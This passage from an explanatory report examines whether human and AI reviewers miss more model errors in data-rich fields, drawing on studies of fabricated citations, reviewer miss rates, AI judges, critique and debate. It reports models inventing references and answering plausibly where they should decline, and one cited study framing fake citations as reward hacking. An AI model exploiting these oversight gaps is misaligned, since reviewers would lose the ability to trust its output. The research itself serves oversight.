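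Chen and colleagues provide a comparison that largely holds pre-training constant. In lists of 15 references, the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B got 2.9% completely right, while a version that DeepSeek had instead trained to imitate the step-by-step reasoning of its R1 model got 0.4%. For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. Ordinary instruction tuning made little difference in Qwen3-30B. Some kinds of post-training therefore seem to weaken recall of facts from the pre-training text.

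More recent models still fabricate citations when they have to rely on memory. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (2026), Seifi and Seyfi asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 in March 2026 for recent papers on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. They disabled search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Of the 300 references, 28% did not exist. The rate was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4. Rates also varied by topic, but ten references per model on each topic are too few to show much about the effect of training data density.

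Search should weaken the link between training density and errors, because a model can copy a reference from a database without having memorized it. Naser expects lower error rates from systems that search scholarly indexes, and search considerably raised scores in the ORQA test of occupational rules described earlier. But Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit. When they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average rate of invalid citations rose from 53% to 55%, and GPT-5's from 43% to 59%. They used a third-party service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools, so this is weak evidence about the products people use.

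If training data includes little structural engineering because the field's journals charge for access, a search tool may be unable to read those journals either. Search could then remove most errors about AI research but fewer about structural engineering, widening the gap in error rates between data-rich and data-poor fields.

### Errors that come from frequent text

So far, more text has mostly meant fewer errors, but some errors happen because a pattern is so common. For example, a model can blend several famous things. Ian Goodfellow was the lead author of "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 recommended "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", supposedly from 2023. The journal and authors match those of the 2020 paper, but no paper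 has that title. Niimi suggests that the model merged several similar records. A lack of text about the 2020 paper is an unlikely cause, since it has 19,612 citations.

Popular misconceptions are another source of errors. If most of the text on a question repeats the same false belief, more of that text should make the false answer more likely. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of error their proof leaves out, since it assumes the training text is true. They note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Post-training probably works best on misconceptions well known enough for developers to look for.

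Small mistakes can spread in the same way. Xu and colleagues found 16 conference papers that cite "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". The wrong version may have come from a website's citation button, and it passed peer review at three major AI conferences. Google Scholar lists 220 citations of it. A model trained on those reference lists has 220 examples of the mistake in its training data, although the correct title probably appears there much more often.

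A third kind of error occurs when a question resembles a famous one but has a different answer. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. If the puzzle is changed so that the bat costs $1.00, the ball does cost 10 cents. A model that follows the familiar pattern would still give 5 cents, and it might add the usual explanation of why 10 cents is wrong.

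A wrong answer to an altered puzzle does not prove that the model was reciting, though. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) includes a real chat from 2023 in which a user asked about a bat and a ball that cost $1.20 together, where the ball cost 20 cents more than the bat. The bat therefore cost 50 cents. The model set up the right equation, *x* + 0.20 + *x* = 1.20, but made errors in the algebra. To show that memorization caused such errors, researchers need to find that wrong answers match the original puzzle's answer more often than chance would predict.

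Medical exam questions allow a similar test. An invented example might describe a toddler with a barking cough and noisy breathing, and offer four answers: croup, which is correct, asthma, bronchiolitis and pneumonia. Researchers could then replace "croup" with "none of the other answers". A model that reasons from the symptoms should choose the new option, while a model that relies on matching familiar cases to familiar diagnoses may pick one of the remaining diseases. The new option might also be harder for anyone to choose, so researchers would also need to make the same change to unpublished questions of similar difficulty. If accuracy dropped much more on the published questions, memorization would be a likely explanation.

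How often something is mentioned can also mislead a model. A model that assumes the more often mentioned country is larger, as described earlier, will wrongly say that Switzerland has a larger area than Mongolia. This error comes from the difference in how often the two countries are discussed, so it cannot be attributed to dense or sparse data alone.

A large amount of text helps less when a model has to calculate the answer. Ren and colleagues examined 800 answers from real conversations in 2023 and found hallucinations in 31% of them, but in 60% of those about mathematics and number problems, even though the web has plenty of text about elementary mathematics. The models were much weaker than today's, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since greatly improved how well models do mathematics.

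### Are these errors more convincing?

For premise 3, it matters whether the errors that remain in well-documented subjects are harder to catch. None of the citation studies above measured how often readers believed the errors, but they offer some indirect evidence.

Invented references to obscure work often show signs of being invented. Seifi and Seyfi found that 54% of fabricated references had neither a DOI nor a PubMed number, which are used to locate papers, compared with 26% of the rest. In Naser's data, only 5% of unconfirmed citations used "et al." for additional authors, compared with 22% of confirmed ones. Invented references also tend to change when a prompt is repeated. Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts and scored how often the same titles came back, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). The highest average for any model was 0.58 for valid citations and 0.23 for invalid ones. Repeating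 the prompt or searching for the paper can therefore help a reader spot an invented reference.

These checks may work less well on errors that come from frequent text. Someone who searches for the false AugMix title will find other papers that cite it. A search for the invented Goodfellow survey will probably bring up the real papers, with the right authors and subject, and a hurried reader may take that as confirmation. The reader may share a misconception that the model has memorized, and the model may well give the same wrong answer every time, so asking again adds false reassurance.

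On the other hand, more people know the facts about a famous subject. Anyone who works on generative adversarial networks is likely to know Goodfellow's papers and wonder why they have never heard of this one, while perhaps a few dozen people could spot a fake paper on digital treatment of body dysmorphic disorder. Which kind of error is more convincing probably depends on the reader. A specialist is most likely to catch the blended title, but may be quicker than an outsider to give the standard answer to an altered version of a familiar case.

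## How often reviewers miss errors in convincing output

According to premise 2, reviewers catch fewer errors in output that reads like expert work. The simplest way to measure their miss rate is to plant errors and count how many get through. Two studies did this with professionals and found high miss rates.

In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). They caught omissions and false statements at similar rates. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of errors when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off.

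Medicine has an enormous literature, so the doctors' results show that review can be weak in a data-rich field, but not that it is weaker there than elsewhere. Neither study included a data-poor subject or a less polished version of the same text for comparison.

### Fluency, rare errors and trust

One way dense training data could raise the miss rate is by making writing more fluent, since readers take fluency as a sign of truth. In the study by Oliveira and colleagues, evaluators rated chatbots' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became more demanding, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted well-formed wrong answers. But the tasks also moved from questions with plenty of data to questions with little certainty, so the evaluators relied more on fluency where data was thinner. The rating forms also changed between rounds, and the evaluators may have grown tired.

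Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, came closer to isolating the effect of polish. They rewrote models' explanations for their answers in a formal, professional style, without changing the answers. AI raters then judged whether each answer was right. If polish hid errors, the raters should have done worse on the rewritten versions. Across three models and four sets of questions, their scores rose in six cases and fell in six, by at most 0.04 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is only weak evidence against an effect of fluency, because the raters weren't human, the scores cover right answers as well as wrong ones, and the original explanations were probably fluent already.

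There is better evidence that people respond to explanations. Zhu and colleagues cite several experiments in which an AI's explanation made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether or not the AI was right. But an explanation adds apparent reasoning as well as polish, so these experiments don't show which of the two persuades people.

Dense training data would probably strengthen the effect of fluency only a little, because post-training gives a model much the same smooth style in every field, at least in languages with plenty of text. But dense data can add correct jargon and the names of real researchers, which make a false statement look familiar to a specialist.

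People are also worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarizes research on monitoring tasks, in which observers detect a smaller share of signals as the signals become rarer and as they watch for longer. Lapses of attention are one reason, but checking less can also be a sensible use of time.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when checking a draft saves time. A reviewer compares the draft with a company's financial statement, one line at a time. Each lookup takes 3 minutes, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. Checking everything takes nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts (27/600) contain an error. The AI reviewer in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When given the true error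 rate, it checked more as errors became more common.

The table uses these figures to show how much checking is worthwhile at two other error rates, both invented. The average saving per draft is the error rate times the share of errors caught times 600 minutes, minus the time spent checking.

| Lookups | Minutes spent | Errors caught | Minutes saved, 4% error rate | Minutes saved, 10% error rate |
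|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 32% | 4.7 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 48% | 2.5 | 19.8 |
| 9 | 27 | 100% | −3.0 | 33.0 |

At a 4% error rate, a single lookup saves the most time, and 27 of every 1,000 drafts go out with an undetected error. At 10%, checking everything saves the most time, and no errors get through. A field where the model makes fewer errors can therefore have more undetected ones, even if its reviewers are rational. This result depends on a reviewer who knows the error rate and a check that catches every error, which most professional work lacks. The catch rates are also rough, because each comes from only 25 drafts.

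When people miss more of the rarer errors, they may have become worse at recognizing them, or they may simply need more evidence before they object. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. It measures the ability to tell right from wrong as

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct outputs rejected),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. The experts in *EduPanel* score about 1.1. Reviewers who caught 71% of errors and rejected 29% of correct ratings would have the same score. They would miss about half as many errors only because they object more readily.

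Of the possible effects on reviewers, this one is most clearly connected to dense training data, because models tend to make fewer errors on well-documented facts and topics.

Finally, people defer to a system that is usually right. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) describes research on automation in several critical fields, which found that people accept a system's wrong suggestions and overlook problems it doesn't address. A code reviewer, for example, may approve a duplicated routine or overlook a missing test.

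If reviewers learned how often a model is right in each field, they would defer to it more where its training data is dense. But someone who has watched a chatbot answer hundreds of everyday questions correctly may trust it just as much on an obscure one. Trust earned in data-rich fields would then lead reviewers to accept the most errors in data-poor fields, where more of the answers are wrong.

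### More capable models and plausible wrong answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied how people check language models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM family, including both base models and models that had gone through post-training. They chose five kinds of task whose difficulty they could measure.

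| Task | What the model had to do | Measure of difficulty | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to 100 digits | How often a digit carries over | 3,142 |
| Anagrams | Unscramble a word of 3 to 20 letters | Number of letters | 1,570 |
| Geography | Name the largest city within a given distance of another city | How little known the city is | 2,341 |
| Science | Answer multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | Human judgments | 1,544 |
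| Transformations | Extract or rearrange information in a text | Length of the text and amount of change | 730 |

The researchers put each question to the models in 15 different wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. Software sorted these into correct, incorrect and avoidant, a category that covers refusals and replies that don't answer the question. A first survey asked people how hard they expected the questions to be, which gave all five tasks a common scale of difficulty. In a second survey, paid online participants, most of them not experts, judged whether models' answers were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

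The larger and more heavily post-trained models gave more correct answers, but they also gave plausible wrong answers to many questions that the other models had avoided answering. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. The models did worse on harder questions, as people would expect, but they also failed on easy ones. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right on any task, after correcting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4, however, made almost no errors on science questions of up to medium difficulty.

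People's checking did not make up for these errors. Zhou and colleagues looked for a range of difficulty where models made few errors and people caught most of them. They found it only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" may take a while, but anyone can confirm in seconds that "quoting" uses the same letters. On harder questions, people did not reject more answers, even though more were wrong. Futurism reports that they misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. That figure appears to include correct answers they rejected as well as errors they missed, so it isn't a miss rate.

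The geography task measures difficulty by how little known a city is, which is a rough proxy for how sparse the training data is. The models were less accurate on obscure cities, which fits the earlier evidence on error rates. If participants were no more suspicious of those answers, as the overall pattern suggests, they missed more errors on obscure cities than on famous ones. That would support the view that oversight is weakest in data-poor fields. Participants' success with additions and anagrams fits the view that ease of checking matters most.

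Work on newer models has mostly repeated this study's tests of model errors but not its test of human checking. AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the *Nature* paper, says that OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still failed on easy questions and still answered when they should have declined, but it mentions no new test of human checking. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), which had no human reviewers, removed faulty questions from a set of simple tests and found that almost every leading model still made mistakes on almost every test.

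Zhu and colleagues measured how well raters could judge the answers of seven models, including Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The most accurate models' answers tended to be the hardest to judge, and the difference came mainly from wrong answers. Training a small model on human preferences had a similar effect. One likely cause is better explanations for wrong answers, but a stronger model's remaining errors may also be harder to spot. The researchers partly controlled for this by grouping answers according to whether a rater could judge them without any explanation.

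These raters were AI models too. In a small human test, 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation, which should have helped them find mistakes.

### What experts notice

Experts should be harder to fool than the participants in Zhou and colleagues' survey, but they may not look for every kind of error. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience, recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each picked three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, answered the questions using passages that a search tool had found in the papers.

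In the first part of a two-hour session, the experts read the answers and commented freely on any problems. In the second part, they went through a checklist of possible errors. The table shows how many experts noticed certain kinds of error in each part. The second column appears to count only new findings.

| Kind of error | Unprompted | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of a paper | 10 | 0 |
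| Right general idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| False citation details, such as authors or journals | 1 | 8 |

Six of the experts noticed hallucinations unprompted, but no more than three noticed any one kind. Only one spotted false citation details, by chance, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With the checklist, eight experts found such details, though the paper's text names only five. Rereading the answers probably doesn't fully explain this increase, because the experts found almost no new errors of interpretation on the second look.

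These are counts of experts rather than errors, so they don't give a miss rate, but they suggest why knowledgeable people miss errors. The experts knew the papers better than anyone and immediately saw when an answer misrepresented one, even if it would have sounded right to an outsider. But they were reading for meaning and didn't check the citation details, most of which they could have confirmed with a quick search.

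Data-rich fields usually have more experts, so it matters how much better experts are than novices at catching the same errors. There is little direct evidence on this. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages were not compared with novices, and similar experiments with lawyers are hard to find.

In programming, the closest thing to a comparison is a three-person pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026). A programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with planted errors. Only the programmer noticed a flaw that would let an attacker insert commands into a database. All three noticed an ethical problem, which took no technical knowledge to see. Even the programmer only partly spotted a contradiction about how the system should process data.

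Spinellis argues that junior programmers are at particular risk, because judging code takes the same skills as writing it. Programmers used to have to understand a system before they could change it, but now, if an AI-written change passes the automated tests, a reviewer can approve it without understanding it. *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023) reports a similar difficulty in mathematics, where some participants who doubted they could solve a problem themselves rated a wrong solution as completely correct.

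### Invented references at AI conferences

AI research is a useful test case because it is a data-rich field and many of its reviewers study the systems that invent references. Xu and colleagues audited 56,381 papers that four AI and four computer security conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 of about 2.2 million citations, and 16 assistants spent a month checking the flagged ones by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid citations in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers audited. Of the invalid citations, 603 were to works that nobody could trace, and 136 were to real works with badly wrong details.

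Many of these errors have nothing to do with AI. Between 2020 and 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT, an average of 0.89% of papers contained an invalid citation. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing suggests that AI writing tools contributed to the increase, but Xu and colleagues could not establish which citations a model had generated.

Other audits found different numbers, mainly because they counted different things. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, and reported 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them, about 1%. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, also counted references to real papers whose author lists were substantially wrong. They found that roughly one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references, and some award-winning papers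 had them too.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified GPTZero's 100 citations. Three to five expert reviewers had reviewed each of the papers containing them. Two-thirds were entirely invented, and 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a paper they never wrote. Four gave a working link to a different paper. Ansari argues that the fakes survived because they passed several quick checks at once, such as whether the title sounded right for the field, the author's name was familiar, or the link worked.

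However, some of the fakes would have failed any check. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and had a note that the web address would follow. Another listed John Smith and Jane Doe. Readers don't need to know about AI to be suspicious of these, so the reviewers probably never read them.

Reviewers' accounts of their habits support this explanation. Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 76.7% said they don't check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. Across all 94 respondents, 91.5% said that accurate citations are mainly the authors' responsibility. The sample is small, and because people tend to exaggerate how careful they are, the true share who don't check thoroughly could be even higher. According to a statement quoted in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026), NeurIPS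 had told its 2025 reviewers to flag hallucinations, but evidently they still missed some.

Even a conscientious reviewer might stop checking references, because thorough checking takes a lot of work and would rarely find an error. The papers in Xu and colleagues' audit average 39 citations each, and NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025. At that average, its volunteer reviewers would have had about 840,000 references to check. At the 2025 rate of 1.61%, a reviewer who reads five papers a year would see one with an invalid citation about once every 12 years, if submissions are like published papers.

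The audits cover only fakes that got through, so none of this rules out an effect of convincing form. Two of Ansari's 100 citations were mainly unfinished placeholders. If placeholders also made up 2% of the fakes in submitted papers, they got through as often as the others, and plausibility made no difference. If they made up 10%, a placeholder was only about a fifth as likely to get through as a more plausible fake. Comparing submissions with accepted papers would show which is closer. GPTZero has already found more than 50 fabricated citations in papers submitted to another conference, ICLR 2026, including some in papers with an average score of 8 out of 10.

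Nobody can calculate a miss rate from these audits because they don't show how many fake references the reviewers caught, and authors may have added some references after the review.

The case still weakens two of the arguments that data-rich fields are safer. AI research has plenty of experts, and references are among the easiest things to check, but neither helps if reviewers don't check the references. But the case doesn't show that data-rich fields are worse. In Xu and colleagues' audit, the share of papers with invalid citations was almost the same in AI (1.08%) as in computer security (1.01%).

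The problem also exists in smaller fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reports 17 hallucinated references at the 2026 meeting of a major computing education conference, up from three the year before. They appeared in 2.3% of the papers. The study's method differs from the one used for NeurIPS, so comparing the rates can't show which conference's reviewers are more careful. The rates also depend on how many authors use AI and how often it invents references in their field.

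### An experiment that varies density and measures misses

None of these studies varies training density and measures the miss rate in the same experiment. A study that did both could adapt the housing-law test described earlier to summaries of medical conditions written for patients. Researchers would choose pairs of conditions that are about equally hard to explain but appear at very different rates in an open model's training data. The model would write a summary of each condition, and the researchers would plant the same kinds of error in each, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning.

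Doctors would then review the summaries with a fact sheet for each condition, since most doctors know more about common conditions than rare ones. If the doctors can look up every fact, a difference in how many errors they miss is more likely to come from how they read the text.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers would vary three other things independently of the topic:

- **Fluency:** each summary has a polished version and a clumsy one, with identical errors.
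- **Rarity:** some doctors get a batch in which 2% of the summaries contain an error, and others get one in which 30% do.
- **Trust:** some doctors hear beforehand that the model has an excellent record, and others hear nothing about it.

If doctors missed more errors in the polished versions, that would be direct evidence for premise 2. If they missed more only when errors were rare or the model came with a good record, dense data could still weaken oversight, but expert-sounding prose would not be the reason. The researchers would also have to count how many correct summaries the doctors rejected, to tell whether the doctors were being careless or cautious.

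The batches with rare errors would need many reviews, because estimating a miss rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 errors. At an error rate of 2%, that is 5,000 reviews for each combination of topic, fluency and trust. This may be one reason researchers usually plant far more errors than reviewers would see at work, which probably makes the reviewers more alert than usual.

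A test with planted errors also can't detect whether dense training data changes the kind of errors a model makes. A second round could use the model's own errors, with a separate team checking every summary to find them. Suppose doctors missed similar shares of the planted errors on common and rare conditions, but a larger share of the model's own errors on common ones. The difference would then probably come from the errors themselves rather than from how doctors read.

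## AI-assisted and automated checking across fields

Reviewers often miss errors when they work unaided, but they can use tools. If the tools work better in data-rich fields, they could make up for the output being more convincing there, which would count against premise 3. Some tools are AI models that judge the output. Others, such as software tests and proof checkers, follow a fixed procedure whose result doesn't depend on how convincing the output sounds.

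### Critique, debate and AI judges

In critique, a model lists possible faults in an output to help a person or another model judge it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which such critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries.

In debate, two AI models argue for different answers in front of a less knowledgeable judge. Supporters hope that false claims are harder to defend than to refute, so that the honest side tends to win. But debate may reward answers that are easy to defend. A model could be right because it has learned a subtle pattern that it can't explain, and then lose to an opponent with a clear argument for the wrong answer.

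An AI judge is a model that reads an output and gives a verdict or a score, often with no person involved. This makes it practical to check millions of outputs, but a human reviewer may never see an error that the judge misses.

### What reviewers know that models don't

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on whether simple aids help people judge a model's answers better. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model answered 75% of them correctly.

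In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered one question on each subject, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a very simple form of debate. Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after, but people could have reached 75% by copying the model's original answers. Reading both arguments made no significant difference overall, although it seemed to help when the model was wrong.

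In the second experiment, people had more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to guide their research. They got 73% right, and the other half got 74%. Ten other people used web search without ever seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

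After their research, the freelancers were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones, and this included a group paid $15 for each correct answer. Experts also thought that only about 40% of the AI-written questions meant to help the freelancers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022 was more encouraging, because people who consulted a model did better than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes the data and finds that, on factual questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. It suggests that people may have answered quickly when they already knew the answer, and otherwise questioned the model for a while before accepting what it told them. In that case, much of the improvement came from facts that the people knew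 and the model didn't, and little from skill at spotting errors.

The evidence for this is indirect, because hard questions would also lead to longer chats and more wrong answers. The explanation also doesn't cover Bowman and colleagues' reading comprehension test, where participants again did better with the model but the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy.

If the explanation is right, though, it has an awkward consequence for data-rich fields. Suppose a person corrects the model whenever they know the answer and accepts its answer otherwise. Their combined accuracy is then

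*a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy and *k* is the share of its errors for which the person knows the right answer. With invented values of 75% for *a* and 40% for *k*, the pair gets 85% right. A model trained on more of what people in the field have written would know many of the facts that the person used to supply. Its accuracy might rise to 95%, while the person could correct only 10% of its remaining errors. The pair would then get 95.5% right. The miss rate has risen from 60% to 90%, so the human review has become almost useless, yet the undetected-error rate has fallen from 15% to 4.5%.

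Vaccaro and colleagues' review of 106 experiments, which *Confirmation bias* summarizes, found that when people were better than AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone. When AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than AI alone.

The effect should be weaker where experts know a lot that nobody has written down, such as how a particular hospital's equipment tends to fail. Large fields also have many experts who know different things, so an organization can send a question to someone likely to know the answer.

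### Finding flaws in surgery, law and Lojban

*FindTheFlaws* tests AI checkers on questions with worked answers, covering several subjects, and experts have marked the errors in the answers. Lojban almost certainly has the least training data of these subjects, though the researchers did not measure this. For surgery, law and Lojban, they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write arguments for both answers to each question, and at least two experts reviewed every sentence. Other models then judged whether each sentence was flawed. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, excluding sentences on which the experts disagreed.

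| | Surgery | Law | Lojban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (share of sentences that are flawed) | 31% | 47% | 62% |
| Miss rate | 17% | 14% | 8% |
| Correct sentences wrongly rejected | 11% | 8% | 30% |
| Undetected-error rate | 5.3% | 6.8% | 5.1% |
| Share of accepted sentences that are flawed | 8% | 12% | 16% |

Claude missed errors in surgery at twice the rate it did in Lojban, which fits the claim that errors are harder to catch in data-rich fields, but the gap is partly due to Claude objecting more readily in Lojban, even to correct sentences. The measure *d*′ shows how well a model tells right from wrong, regardless of how readily it objects. Claude's *d*′ was about 2.2 in surgery and 1.9 in Lojban, and all five models in the 2025 tests scored higher in surgery.

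The undetected-error rates in surgery and Lojban are almost equal because surgery's lower error rate offsets its higher miss rate. The sentences Claude accepted were still less reliable in Lojban, where about one in six was flawed.

These error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because half the arguments were written to defend a wrong answer. There were only ten law questions, and the Lojban questions asked which of two sentences was grammatical, a different task from choosing a treatment. The results also depend heavily on the checker. OpenAI's o3-mini missed 15% of the errors in surgery but 52% of those in law, although both fields have enormous literatures.

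A checker should also be able to identify what is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on this in an updated version of *FindTheFlaws*. The table shows how often the best model and human experts each identified the error the original reviewers had found.

| Subject | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Law | 82% | 59% |
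| Arguments about Python programs | 77% | 60% |
| Surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% |

In the 2025 version, every model scored well below the human expert on Lojban. OpenAI's o3 has since caught up, and the best model now scores slightly higher on Lojban than on any of the data-rich subjects. AI checkers therefore don't seem to have the large advantage in data-rich fields that they would need to offset weaker human review there.

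However, the researchers' choice of material makes the comparison uneven. They picked most of the medical questions because GPT-4 had answered them wrongly, and the faulty Python programs because GPT-4 had missed the bugs, which makes both subjects look harder than they usually are. They also used a Claude model to judge whether two descriptions of an error matched, and its judgments may have been biased toward some styles of explanation.

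### When the judge makes the same mistakes

An AI judge may miss an error because it has learned the same mistake as the model it is judging. Two models trained on the same web pages could both have learned a popular misconception, or the wrong AugMix paper title that Google Scholar lists 220 times. When a fact is rare, models have less to copy, so their guesses are more likely to differ. For example, three chatbots gave three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, so anyone who compared the answers would have known that at least two were wrong.

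This could make an AI judge weakest where training data is densest. Suppose a judge notices every error except those it would have made itself. If a model gets 4% of answers wrong in a data-rich field and the judge shares three-quarters of those errors, 3% of all answers are undetected errors. If the model gets 20% wrong in a data-poor field but the judge shares only a tenth of those errors, the figure is 2%. The undetected-error rate is higher in the data-rich field even though the model makes a fifth as many errors there. In the data-poor field, however, the judge would also disagree with many correct answers, and a person would have to find out which model was right.

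Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favor models that make similar mistakes. Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models will agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An older measure corrects for this with the formula

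similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

Nine models judged the answers of 39 models to difficult questions in 14 subjects, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this was because the similar models were often more accurate, but with accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the small Qwen model got 41% right on a multiple-choice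 version of the test and the Llama model got 51%.

So choosing a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee an independent check. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes have become more similar as the models have grown more capable. This may be one reason the AI raters in Zhu and colleagues' study had the most trouble with the most accurate models, though subtler mistakes could also explain it.

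Neither study shows that the density of training data is the cause. Similar models may share a design or post-training method, and more capable models differ from weaker ones in many ways besides their data. A direct test would group questions by how often the relevant facts appear in an open training dataset, then measure how often two models give the same wrong answer in each group. Without such a test, the idea that judges fail most in data-rich fields is plausible but unproven.

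Goel and colleagues also found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two had made different mistakes. Likewise, a human reviewer contributes most by knowing things the model doesn't. Such differences in knowledge may be harder to find if everyone in a field learns from the same large literature.

### Checking whether a citation exists

A citation gives a checker something definite to look up. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 100 citations from published papers, 50 valid and 50 invalid, and asked the models to judge each one. Average accuracy was 38%. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%. It reached 56% by rejecting all 50 invalid citations and 44 of the 50 valid ones.

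These scores are strangely low, since random guessing should give about 50%. The valid citations may have been unusually hard to find, or replies without a clear verdict may have counted as wrong. The web search may also have partly failed, as it did in the researchers' main test. All the citations came from papers on AI and computer security, so the test can't show whether models are better checkers in some fields than in others.

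The same researchers' database software did much better on citations that models had generated. They checked 400 citations it had accepted and 400 it had rejected, and found that it had wrongly accepted none and wrongly rejected eight. The software compares each title with records in scholarly databases and on the web, so an invented title is no more likely to pass because it sounds convincing.

Database checks are less conclusive when the databases are incomplete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 openly available models 900 questions about US federal court cases, scientific papers and medical research, then looked up their citations in five databases. The lookups matched a human checker's verdicts on only 46% of a sample. The results often didn't show whether a citation didn't exist or was just missing from the databases, so Naboulsi added an AI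 judge that could search the web.

On questions about little-cited court cases, between 5.5% and 7.8% of answers cited only sources that the process could not verify, depending on the model's stage of training. This was roughly thirty times the rate for academic questions. Part of the gap arose because academic databases don't cover US case law, so Naboulsi recorded a legal citation as unverifiable, rather than fabricated, if a free database of court opinions had no match. The result therefore reflects the databases' coverage more than how often models invent cases. This still matters for oversight, because a reviewer with the same databases couldn't verify the citations either.

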